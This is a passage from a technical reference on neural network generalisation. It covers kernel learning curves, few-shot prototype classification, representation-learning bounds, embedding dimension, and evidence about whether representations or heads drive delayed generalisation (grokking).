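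κ = λ + Σ κη_ρ/(κ + Pη_ρ).

Their formula for the error can then be written as

E = (Σ t_ρ(1 − L_ρ)² + σ²γ)/(1 − γ), where γ = (1/P) Σ L_ρ².

The eigenvalues determine how quickly the head learns each mode. A mode is half learned when Pη_ρ equals κ, so the head learns strong modes first. Without a ridge, the equation for κ makes the shares L_ρ add up to P, which amounts to one mode's worth of learning per example, and the strong modes account for most of this total. The target enters the formula only through t_ρ, so the error is small when most of the target's variance lies in modes the head has already learned. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for differences between random training sets, because the unlearned part of the target disturbs the estimates of the other modes. When all N eigenvalues are equal, both L_ρ and γ are P/N, and without noise the formula reduces to 1 − P/N.

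The table applies the formula to a representation with 10 strong modes and 90 weak ones whose eigenvalues are 100 times smaller, without noise or a ridge. The middle column is for 100 equal modes. (The reference calculated these values. The formula is exact only for large numbers of examples, though Canatar and colleagues found it accurate for surprisingly small ones.)

| Examples | Error, target in the strong modes | Error, 100 equal modes | Error, target in the weak modes |
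|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 95% | 157% |
| 10 | 15% | 90% | 216% |
| 20 | 1% | 80% | 154% |
| 50 | 0.03% | 50% | 69% |

When the target depends only on the strong modes, the head learns almost as fast as if the 90 weak modes did not exist. A representation can therefore reduce the data needed without discarding any dimensions, as long as it makes the useful ones much stronger. But if the target depends only on the weak modes, the same representation is worse than one that gives every mode equal strength. The head first fits the answers using the strong modes, even though they are unrelated to the target, and its error rises above that of a head that always outputs zero.

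Canatar and colleagues measure this match between target and representation by C(ρ), the share of the target's variance in the strongest ρ modes. If one target has a higher C(ρ) than another at every ρ, the theory predicts a lower relative error for it at every training set size.

They tested this on handwritten digits, using the kernel of a very wide two-layer network. The eigenvalues for telling 0 from 1 and 8 from 9 were nearly the same, but telling 0 from 1 took fewer examples because C(ρ) rose faster for that task. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones. For a real two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units, the match held until the training set was large enough for the network's finite width to matter.

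The same theory explains why a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn a quadratic function of D inputs, the figure Kumar and colleagues used in their account of grokking. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, a fully connected lazy network has about D modes for linear functions and about D²/2 weaker modes for quadratic functions. With D = 100, it learns the linear part of a target from a few hundred examples but needs several thousand for the quadratic part.

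When examples are few, the weakest modes have little effect on generalisation. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* makes this point about neurons in the brain, where an earlier proposal had linked generalisation to how fast the smallest eigenvalues decay. Codes with the same smoothness can differ greatly in how well they support learning from a few examples, because their strongest modes differ. To learn modular addition, any fixed kernel needs a constant fraction of the addition table, because nothing makes the right modes strong before training.

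### Learning a new class from a few examples

People often reuse a trained network to recognise things it was never trained on. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, studied this with ResNet50, an image network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They froze the network and used the 2,048 units in its last layer before the output as the representation. They chose 1,000 new kinds of object, such as coatis and numbats, and tested every pair.

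The head averages the vectors of the m training images in each class to get a prototype, then assigns a new image to the class with the nearer prototype. It classified 92.0% of new images correctly with one training image per class and 98.6% with five. It got only about 50 to 65% right when it used raw pixels or the features of an untrained network.

To explain these results, Sorscher and colleagues treat the vectors of each class as a cloud. For test images from class a, when the alternative is class b, the theory uses these quantities:

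- R_a², the squared radius, is the average squared distance of the cloud's points from its centre.
- s is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a².
- D_a is the cloud's dimension, (Σv_i)²/Σv_i², where v_i is the variance along axis i. It equals 35 if the cloud varies equally along 35 axes, and is close to 1 if a single axis dominates.
- o_a and o_b, the overlaps, measure how much each cloud varies along the line between the centres.

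The signal-to-noise ratio is then approximately

SNR = ½(s + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m) / √(1/(D_a m) + o_b/m + o_a),

and the error on class a is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds this number.

The formula comes from comparing the test vector's squared distances to the two prototypes. The numerator reflects how much farther away the wrong prototype is on average, and the denominator reflects the random variation in that difference. With few examples, each prototype misses the centre of its cloud. The test vector also lies off-centre, and the comparison goes wrong if the two deviations point in similar directions. This seldom happens in a cloud with many dimensions, so the term 1/(D_a m) is small. More examples improve the prototypes and remove every noise term except o_a, which comes from the test image itself.

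Suppose two clouds have equal radius, with s = 0.5 and both overlaps equal to 0.01. With one example per class and D_a = 35, the denominator is √(0.0286 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.22. The SNR is 0.25/0.22 ≈ 1.13, which gives an error of 13%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Examples per class | Error, dimension 10 | Error, dimension 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 13% |
| 5 | 8% | 3% |
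| Unlimited | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Unequal radii give the two classes different error rates. If R_b² is 20% smaller than R_a² and nothing else changes, the error on class a with one example rises from 13% to 25%, because the prototype of a loose cloud tends to be farther from the cloud's own members. Sorscher and colleagues found that a head choosing between prairie gentian and plumbago recognised 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

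Across the pairs of new classes, the formula's predicted errors closely matched the measured ones. However, estimating the shape of a cloud takes many more images than the head is trained on, so the formula can explain why some classes are easy to learn but cannot forecast the error for a class with only five known images. It also keeps only the main terms, omitting, for example, the extra noise that arises when both clouds vary along the same axes (up to another 1/(D_a m) for identical clouds).

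A head can use only some of the representation's units and still keep most of the SNR. Sorscher and colleagues calculate that using M randomly chosen units divides the SNR by √(1 + D/M), where D is the dimension measured with all units. They estimate D at about 35 for ResNet50, so a head that uses 200 of the 2,048 units keeps about 92% of the SNR.

Other researchers have since applied the theory to visual puzzles and brain scans. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* uses one cloud for each rule that a row of pictures can follow, and reports accurate predictions. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found that differences in accuracy between regions of the human visual cortex came mainly from the distance between the centres, whereas differences between the layers of artificial networks came mostly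 from the dimension.

More dimensions help here, even though additional features require more data in the formula 1 − P/N. Fitting the prototype head does not involve solving for N separate weights, so more dimensions do not add unknowns. The comparison also holds the radius fixed, so a cloud with more dimensions varies less along each of them.

The best dimension depends on what the head has to do, and more dimensions are a disadvantage when it must separate many known classes at once. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) defines radius R and dimension D somewhat differently, and gives the number of randomly labelled clouds per unit that a linear head can separate as about (1 + 1/R²)/D. For R = 1, going from 10 dimensions to 20 halves this number from 0.2 to 0.1.

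### Two data budgets

A frozen representation usually comes from earlier training on other data. In *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) account for both the number of examples used to learn the representation and the number used to fit the new head. They assume T source tasks with n examples each. In every task, the answer depends on the same k linear combinations of the d input variables, but each task weights them differently. The learner fits one shared linear map from d dimensions to k and a separate head for each source task. It then freezes the map and fits a new head to m examples of a target task.

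They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected error on the target task beyond the unavoidable noise is at most of order

dk/(nT) + k/m,

in units of the noise variance and leaving out logarithmic factors. The map has dk weights, and all nT source examples help to determine them. The new head has only k weights, which it must learn from the m target examples. Without the source tasks, the learner would have to find d weights from the target examples alone, with an error of order d/m.

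If d = 1,000 and k = 10, and we ignore the unknown constants, 50 source tasks of 2,000 examples each make the first term 10,000/100,000 = 0.1. With 100 target examples, the second term is also 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Learning the target task from scratch would take 5,000 examples to reach the same error, so the representation saves 4,900 examples on each new task. If the source tasks have no other use, it takes 21 new tasks to save more than the 100,000 examples used to learn the representation.

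More target data cannot make up for a poor map. With 10,000 target examples, the second term falls to 0.001 but the total stays above 0.1, and learning from scratch would do equally well.

The most important condition is that the source tasks are diverse, meaning that their heads cover all k directions of the shared representation about equally. Formally, if W is the k × T matrix of the true source heads, each of length about 1, the square of its smallest singular value must be at least of order T/k. If none of the 50 source tasks uses the tenth combination of inputs, for example, no amount of source data will reveal it, and predictions will be less accurate on a target task that depends on it.

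Diversity also explains why every source example can tighten the bound. Earlier theories assumed only that the source tasks were a random sample of all possible tasks. Under that assumption, an error of order 1/T can remain even with unlimited data for each task, because a small sample of tasks may lack something needed for the target task.

Du and colleagues also require n to be well above d, so each source task must have enough data for a learner to solve it on its own. The bound therefore doesn't cover building a representation from many tasks that are each too small to learn separately. They require m to be well above k, T to be at least 2k, and the source inputs to vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. The bound applies to the best possible fit to the source data, which gradient descent may not find.

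### How the representation depends on the data

None of these theories describes a network that learns its representation and its head from the same examples, as in the addition table. Canatar and colleagues' learning curve takes the eigenvalues as given, and the few-shot theory takes the clouds as given. Du and colleagues do account for the error from learning the representation, and also prove related bounds for nonlinear representations, including those of two-layer networks. But they learn the representation from separate source tasks, not from the examples that train the final head.

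This omission can hide the most important feature of a learning curve. In an example made up for this reference, a network has 100 equal features when it trains on fewer than 30 examples, but compresses them into the 10 useful ones when it trains on 30 or more. Its error would be 71% with 29 examples and zero with 30. The curves for 100 fixed features and for 10 fixed features contain no such drop. A critical training fraction can likewise arise from a change in the representation, which a theory of the head alone cannot predict.

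Sorscher and colleagues confirmed experimentally that the representation depends on the training data, though they did not derive this dependence. Networks trained on more kinds of object learned new kinds better, and the geometry of the clouds changed smoothly as the number of kinds grew.

Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, isolate the representation's effect on accuracy in a small experiment. The task is to tell which of two intersecting discs a point lies on. They always trained the head on 15 labelled points, but varied the number of unlabelled points used to learn the representation from 10 to 1,000. One method trained the representation to give similar vectors to a point and an altered copy of it, for example with some coordinates hidden. Its accuracy rose with the number of unlabelled points. Kernel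 principal component analysis, which uses no altered copies, did not benefit from more points. Since the head's data never changed, the improvement came entirely from the representation. Esser and colleagues list a theory of such improvements among the open questions.

### Embedding dimension and generalisation

Recent work looks for a single number, the dimension of the learned embeddings, that would indicate how well a trained network generalises. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, prove a bound of this kind. They consider a network that has finished training and compare its average loss on n independent samples with its expected loss on all possible inputs. The main term of the bound on the difference is

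L × C × n^(−1/(d + ε)),

where d is the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings at some layer, C is a constant that depends on the data, and ε is any small positive number. L measures how strongly a small change in an embedding can affect the loss.

The proof first bounds the distance between the sample of n embeddings and the full distribution of embeddings, then uses L to convert that distance into a difference in loss. The distance shrinks slowly in high dimensions because a sample fills the space slowly. Halving the main term takes about 32 times as many samples at d = 5 and about 1,000 times as many at d = 10.

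The theorem does not show how performance improves with more training data, because n is the number of independent samples evaluated on a network that is already fixed. If the loss is bounded, a simpler result shows that its average over such samples approaches the expected loss at a rate of n^(−1/2), whatever the dimension of the embeddings. The bound of Yu and colleagues shrinks more slowly, because dimension, as they define it, is always at least 2. Dimension could therefore be useful only for the training examples, which the theorem does not cover because they helped to shape the network.

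The experiments provide separate, correlational evidence. In five sizes of ResNet trained on small images, Yu and colleagues found that classes with lower-dimensional outputs had a smaller gap between training and test loss. In large pretrained image and language models, lower dimension correlated with higher test accuracy. Narrowing one layer of a six-layer network from 100 units to 10 lowered the dimension, but the gap did not shrink steadily. The later layers became more sensitive to small changes, which may have cancelled the benefit.

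Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, reports the opposite correlation across 52 pretrained image classifiers. Those with a higher effective dimension in the final representation were more accurate, though Yadav does not claim to have proved why. After controlling for the number of weights, the correlation was 0.75 on one image collection and 0.67 on another.

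The two findings can both be true, because the studies measure dimension differently. Yu and colleagues estimate how many directions a point can move in while staying among its neighbours. Yadav applies the formula for D_a to all the classes together, so differences between classes count as well. Imagine a network that maps 1,000 equally common classes to 1,000 tight clusters, all equally far apart. Its effective dimension would be 999, while its intrinsic dimension could be close to zero. (This comparison is the reference's own.)

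Yadav also changed the representations directly and argues that the link is causal. Adding noise lowered accuracy, but noise also destroys information that the head needs, so the change in dimension may not have caused the drop. Removing the directions with the least variance, while keeping 95% of the total, lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points on average across three networks. High accuracy in these networks therefore did not depend on the removed dimensions.

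## Measuring representation and head separately in trained networks

The correlations between dimension and accuracy come from fully trained networks, so they can't show which part of a network limited its performance during training. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues tracked the representation and the head throughout training in networks that generalise late. Their results challenge the strictest version of the view that grokking is a switch from lazy to rich training, and cast doubt on a well-known example of grokking on handwritten digits.

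### Splitting a network at its last layer

Chou and colleagues write the network as

f(x) = Wφ(x).

The function φ turns the input x into a vector, and the matrix W, the last linear layer, turns this vector into one score per answer. The network is split before this last layer because multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks and transformers all end in a linear layer.

In Liu and colleagues' model of the addition table, the embeddings were the whole representation and a multilayer perceptron was the head. Here, all of that perceptron except its last layer would count as representation. A head that is fast in the earlier theories may therefore appear as a fast representation in these measurements. The later split has an advantage for modular addition, because pairs with the same answer can share a vector just before the last layer even though the sums of their embeddings cannot all coincide.

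The main measure is the critical dimension. The vectors φ(x) for each answer form a cloud, as in the theory of few-shot learning. Project the clouds onto a random subspace with n dimensions, and let p(n) be the probability that a flat boundary still separates two of them. If the full representation has N dimensions, the critical dimension is

N_crit = Σ (1 − p(n)), summed over n from 1 to N.

If p(n) jumps from 0 to 1 at some n, N_crit is close to that n. A low N_crit means that two clouds stay apart even after a projection that discards most dimensions.

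This can reveal improvements that the best possible boundary misses. Suppose that two clouds in a plane have centres 2 units apart horizontally and a horizontal standard deviation of 0.5. A vertical line classifies 97.7% of the points correctly, whatever the vertical spread. After projection onto a line at 45 degrees, the best accuracy is 92% if the vertical standard deviation is also 0.5, but only 63% if it is 3. (The reference calculated these figures from a formula in the paper.)

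The second measure is the accuracy of a linear probe, a new linear head that the researchers train on the frozen vectors of the training examples. Strong weight decay makes it hard for the probe to memorise. If the probe does much better on test examples than the network does, the representation contains information that the network's own head does not use.

The third measure compares the last layer's gradients with the answers. Let K be the table of dot products between the vectors of n examples, and let Y be the matrix of their correct answers. If a new head starts from zero and trains on frozen vectors with squared error, its loss initially falls at the rate

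tr(Y K Yᵀ)/n²,

provided that the vectors average to zero and all answers are equally common. Chou and colleagues normalise this quantity so that the overall size of the vectors doesn't matter, and call it alignment. They compute it separately for training and test examples. When it is higher for the training examples, they conclude that the head's updates favour the training set.

### The lazy-to-rich account

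Kumar and colleagues illustrate their explanation of grokking with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The target is ½(β · x)², which depends on a single direction β of the input. The network has N hidden units with weight vectors w_i:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ [w_i · x + (ε/2)(w_i · x)²].

If w̄ is the average of the weight vectors and M is the average of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ, the output is

f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

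In a wide network, M starts close to the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. For the network to match the target everywhere, M must become proportional to ββᵀ, and w̄ must be zero.

The constant α controls how lazy the network is. If α is large, a small change in the weights changes the output a lot, so the network can fit its training set while M barely moves. It fits the training set mostly through w̄, because its initial features favour linear functions over quadratic ones. A linear function can't predict this target on new inputs, so the test loss rises while the training loss falls. Later, M turns towards β and the test loss falls too. The constant ε sets the strength of the initial quadratic features, and a smaller ε lengthens the delay before the test loss falls.

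Several experiments support this account. Lowering α gradually removed the delay in this network, in a two-layer network for modular addition and in a one-layer transformer. It also did so on MNIST, where Kumar and colleagues did not change the size of the initial weights. In another experiment, they replaced the answers with patterns ranked by how strongly the untrained network's features favoured them. The network generalised without delay on the first pattern, late on the 70th and never on the 100th. In the transformer, multiplying weight decay by five removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

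In the polynomial task and in addition modulo 23, the network grokked without weight decay while its weight norm increased, so a falling norm cannot explain the delayed generalisation in these tasks.

Other researchers have developed the idea further. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses two phases of training, a fast one that approaches the lazy solution and a slow one that approaches the rich solution. *Position* (2025) attributes grokking to poor initialisation, which one can avoid by shrinking the initial weights or the output, or by enlarging the targets.

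The polynomial network's output is a plain average over its hidden units, so it has no trainable head. In the lazy phase, small changes in the hidden weights can fit the training set on their own, so the lazy-to-rich account does not require a head that learns faster than the representation.

### What changed before test accuracy rose

Chou and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons and transformers on three tasks: addition modulo 113, composing permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, where the answer depends on 3 of 40 input bits. They used three random seeds per setting and compared the runs where generalisation was delayed with control runs tuned to generalise without a long delay.

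| Task | Network | Training examples, delayed runs | Training examples, control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Multilayer perceptron | 3,164 (50%) | 3,797 (60%) |
| Modular addition | Transformer | 3,797 (60%) | 3,797 (60%) |
| Permutations | Multilayer perceptron | 6,000 (42%) | 10,800 (75%) |
| Permutations | Transformer | 5,760 (40%) | 10,800 (75%) |
| Sparse parity | Multilayer perceptron | 1,200 | 5,000 |
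| Sparse parity | Transformer | 1,000 | 5,000 |

For the first two tasks, they say generalisation starts when test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum. For sparse parity, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the threshold is 60%.

The critical dimension fell well before this point in every setting. On training data, about 20% to 80% of its total fall came before test accuracy rose, depending on the setting. On test data, the share was about 5% to 50%. Alignment was higher for training examples than for test examples, usually by the most after the network had fitted its training set and before it began to generalise. The gap then shrank, and in the control runs it was much smaller throughout. (The averages for the sparse parity transformer are hard to interpret, because only one of its three seeds clearly grokked.)

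From this, Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves slowly from early in training, while the head adapts quickly to the training set. The claim about the representation has better support than the claim about the head. The alignment measure depends only on the vectors φ(x) and the correct answers, not on the head W. A gap in alignment between training and test examples therefore means that the representation has grouped the training examples by answer more clearly than the test examples, so some of the memorising evidently happens before the last layer.

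The early fall in critical dimension on training data may also partly reflect memorisation. The fall on test data is better evidence that the network was learning something general. In some settings, only about 5% of that fall came early. Still, the training and test curves moved closely together in most settings, which would be surprising if the early changes were only memorisation.

The clouds became smaller and lower-dimensional in both multilayer perceptrons and transformers. In multilayer perceptrons, the centres of different clouds came to point in more similar directions, while the directions in which the clouds varied became less similar. In transformers, the centres came to point in less similar directions, and the directions of variation became more similar. The effect on separability is unclear, because the paper states in one place that clouds varying along similar directions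 are easier to separate and in another that they are harder.

### How much of the lazy-to-rich account survives

The abstract of *Two Speeds of Learning* presents the results as contrary to the lazy-to-rich account. The body of the paper makes a narrower claim, against what it calls a strict reading of that account, in which the representation does not start to improve until test accuracy rises. Chou and colleagues' measurements refute this reading for the networks they trained. They also cite Zheng and colleagues, who had earlier found that the features of grokking networks changed noticeably before generalisation began.

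Kumar and colleagues did not claim that every grokking network fits the strict reading. In their transformer experiment, the network soon departed from its linear approximation and still generalised late. They called the transition from lazy to rich training a sufficient but not necessary mechanism for grokking. They also argued that weight decay pushes a network out of the lazy regime, and all six of Chou and colleagues' delayed settings used weight decay. Nobody seems to have measured the critical dimension in the polynomial network, where the strict reading is most likely to be right.

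The control runs even support part of the lazy-to-rich account. To remove the delay, Chou and colleagues reduced the initial scale of the last layer in five of the six settings, which has much the same effect as lowering α. The modular addition transformer provides the cleanest comparison, because both versions trained on 60% of the pairs. Reducing the scale from 2 to 0.3 removed the delay, although the learning rate also rose by design to compensate. (One appendix describes large scales as rich and another describes them as lazy. The second description agrees with Kumar and colleagues.)

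The evidence therefore favours a gradual version of the account, in which a lazier network still improves its features, but more slowly. This fits the continuous scale of richness described at the start of this reference. The evidence does not settle whether the head or the earlier layers do most of the memorising.

### Handwritten digits

Experiments on MNIST matter to these theories because they seemed to show that grokking, and the way it depends on data, extends beyond arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in a three-layer perceptron with 200 units per hidden layer, trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 images with enlarged initial weights, squared error and weight decay. The time to generalise rose steeply as the training set shrank.

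Like the delay law of Truong and colleagues, the explanation by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark relies on a falling weight norm. They held the norm at different values, minimised the training loss at each value, and recorded the test loss. The training loss was near zero for all large norms, whereas the test loss was lowest at an intermediate norm. With more training images, a wider range of norms gave a low test error. Below a certain number of images, no norm did, so they could define a critical data size without knowing the ideal representation. With enlarged initial weights and small training sets, they also produced delayed generalisation on film reviews, where the delay was weak, and in predicting a property of molecules.

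Even in the researchers' own analysis, MNIST is a poor test of how a representation forms. They blended the images with artificial ones in which every pixel equalled the digit's label, an ideal representation for this task. With the full training set, this hardly changed the training or test loss, so the raw pixels were already nearly good enough. In the addition task, by contrast, test loss depended strongly on whether the embeddings were random or evenly spaced.

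Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 images and initial weights six times the usual size. Before test accuracy rose, the critical dimension increased and the linear probe's accuracy fell, so the representation was getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, a sign that the network's own head was overfitting. They call this spurious grokking, because test accuracy rose late due to a poor training recipe rather than the slow formation of a good representation.

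They support this by comparing the network's final accuracy of about 80% with the "near 98%" that a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, can achieve "on the same task". However, they don't give a source for this figure or say how many images the support vector machine was trained on. It looks like a result for the full 60,000 images, and a support vector machine trained on the same 1,000 images as the network would probably do worse. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the recipe and how much from having so little data.

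The control run leaves a similar uncertainty. It used ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, and neither the delay nor the deterioration appeared, but changing both the weights and the amount of data makes it unclear which of them damaged the representation. Other results suggest that the weights were at least partly responsible. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found that increasing the weight norm raised the test error when the training set size was fixed, and Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on MNIST by shrinking the network's output. Repeating the measurements with ordinary weights and 1,000 images would separate the two causes.

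The finding that the representation deteriorates does not depend on the support vector machine. The MNIST curve of generalisation time against training set size resembles the one that Power and colleagues found for permutations, but on MNIST the network seems to spend at least part of the delay recovering from this earlier deterioration. Similar curves can evidently arise from different processes, so the MNIST curve is weak evidence for a theory in which the delay is the time a representation needs to form.

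### Features learned with and without a delay

If the delay in generalising depends on settings such as the initial weights, a network that generalises late might learn the same things as one that generalises early. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared the two by changing only the scale of the initial weights, keeping the training data, architecture and regularisation the same. They counted a run as grokking if the delay was longer than the time the network took to fit its training set.

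One task was addition modulo 113, with 70% of the table as training data. To test whether each hidden unit had learned a single wave, the experiment measured how concentrated the unit's weights were on particular frequencies. The measure is 1 for a single sine or cosine and ½ for equal parts of both at one frequency. It averaged 0.43 in the delayed networks and 0.53 in the others, so both kinds had learned similar waves, though it does not show whether they used the same frequencies.

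The other task, from physics, was to tell ordered grids from disordered ones in the Ising model, where each cell of a grid points up or down. With and without a delay, every unit in the final layer tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring cells disagree. Manning-Coe and colleagues had chosen training examples that can be classified correctly by energy but not by the overall balance of up and down. This choice made the comparison clearer, but it also made both kinds of network more likely to learn the same feature.

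The networks differed in how many weights they needed. In modular addition, networks that started from small weights and trained without a delay lost less accuracy when the researchers set the smallest weights to zero. In the most extreme case, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 5%. But the waves were breaking down in such networks, so the claim that both kinds learn the same features does not apply to them. The advantage also disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and the Ising task showed no clear relationship of this kind.

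Chou and colleagues also froze networks trained on addition modulo 113 and fitted a new linear head to predict the difference of the two numbers instead of their sum. They did the same for permutations, with a related operation. Late in training, the representations of networks that had grokked worked better for the new task than those of the control networks, even though most of the grokking networks had trained on fewer examples. Two representations can therefore be equally good for the original task but differ in what else a linear head can predict from them. Chou and colleagues call these results preliminary and do not explain them.

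The Ising results also suggest that gradual progress may not occur in every task. In modular addition, Manning-Coe and colleagues saw the features develop while test accuracy was still flat, but in the Ising task they saw no such development before the network generalised. They used task-specific measures rather than the critical dimension, so they may have missed changes that another measure would detect.

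### Which predictions about data remain untested

The theories of the addition table predict that structure forms only above a critical training fraction, and forms faster as the fraction rises. Chou and colleagues' measurements test neither prediction, because they used only one training set size for each delayed setting. Most of the control runs used more data, but they also changed the output scale or other settings. Manning-Coe and colleagues likewise used one split for each task. Their results show that a delay can appear or disappear at a fixed training fraction, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' view that the delay depends on how one trains the network.

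When Kumar and colleagues varied the amount of training data in the polynomial task, the network failed to generalise with 50 examples, generalised late with 120, and generalised without a delay with 500. Their account predicts this order, since a lazy network needs more examples than one that learns features. Three sizes are too few to locate the borders between these outcomes or to check how they change with the number of input variables. Kumar and colleagues also say that their theory does not give the exact sample size or training time needed for the transition.

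*Omnigrok* makes a sharper prediction for ordinary addition, based on how the training loss varies with the weight norm and with how disordered the embeddings are. It predicts that a network trained on 45 or 55 examples will eventually reach even spacing, but one trained on 25 or 35 never will. A table of 55 examples corresponds to p = 10, for which the linear equations put the threshold near 22 examples. If *Omnigrok* used this table, the two theories disagree about training sets of 25 and 35 examples. *Omnigrok* considers only embeddings on a straight path between one random arrangement and even spacing, so it may miss other routes to generalisation.

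A direct test would train the same network on several fractions of one table, with all other settings fixed, and track the critical dimension on unseen pairs. If the effective theory applies to such networks, the clouds should stay tangled below the critical fraction and separate sooner as the fraction rises above it. The measurement would need the same number of vectors per answer at every fraction, because clouds with more vectors are harder to separate. Chou and colleagues say they sample 30 vectors from each cloud, but half of the table for p = 113 contains only 28 training pairs per answer on average, so smaller fractions would require smaller samples.
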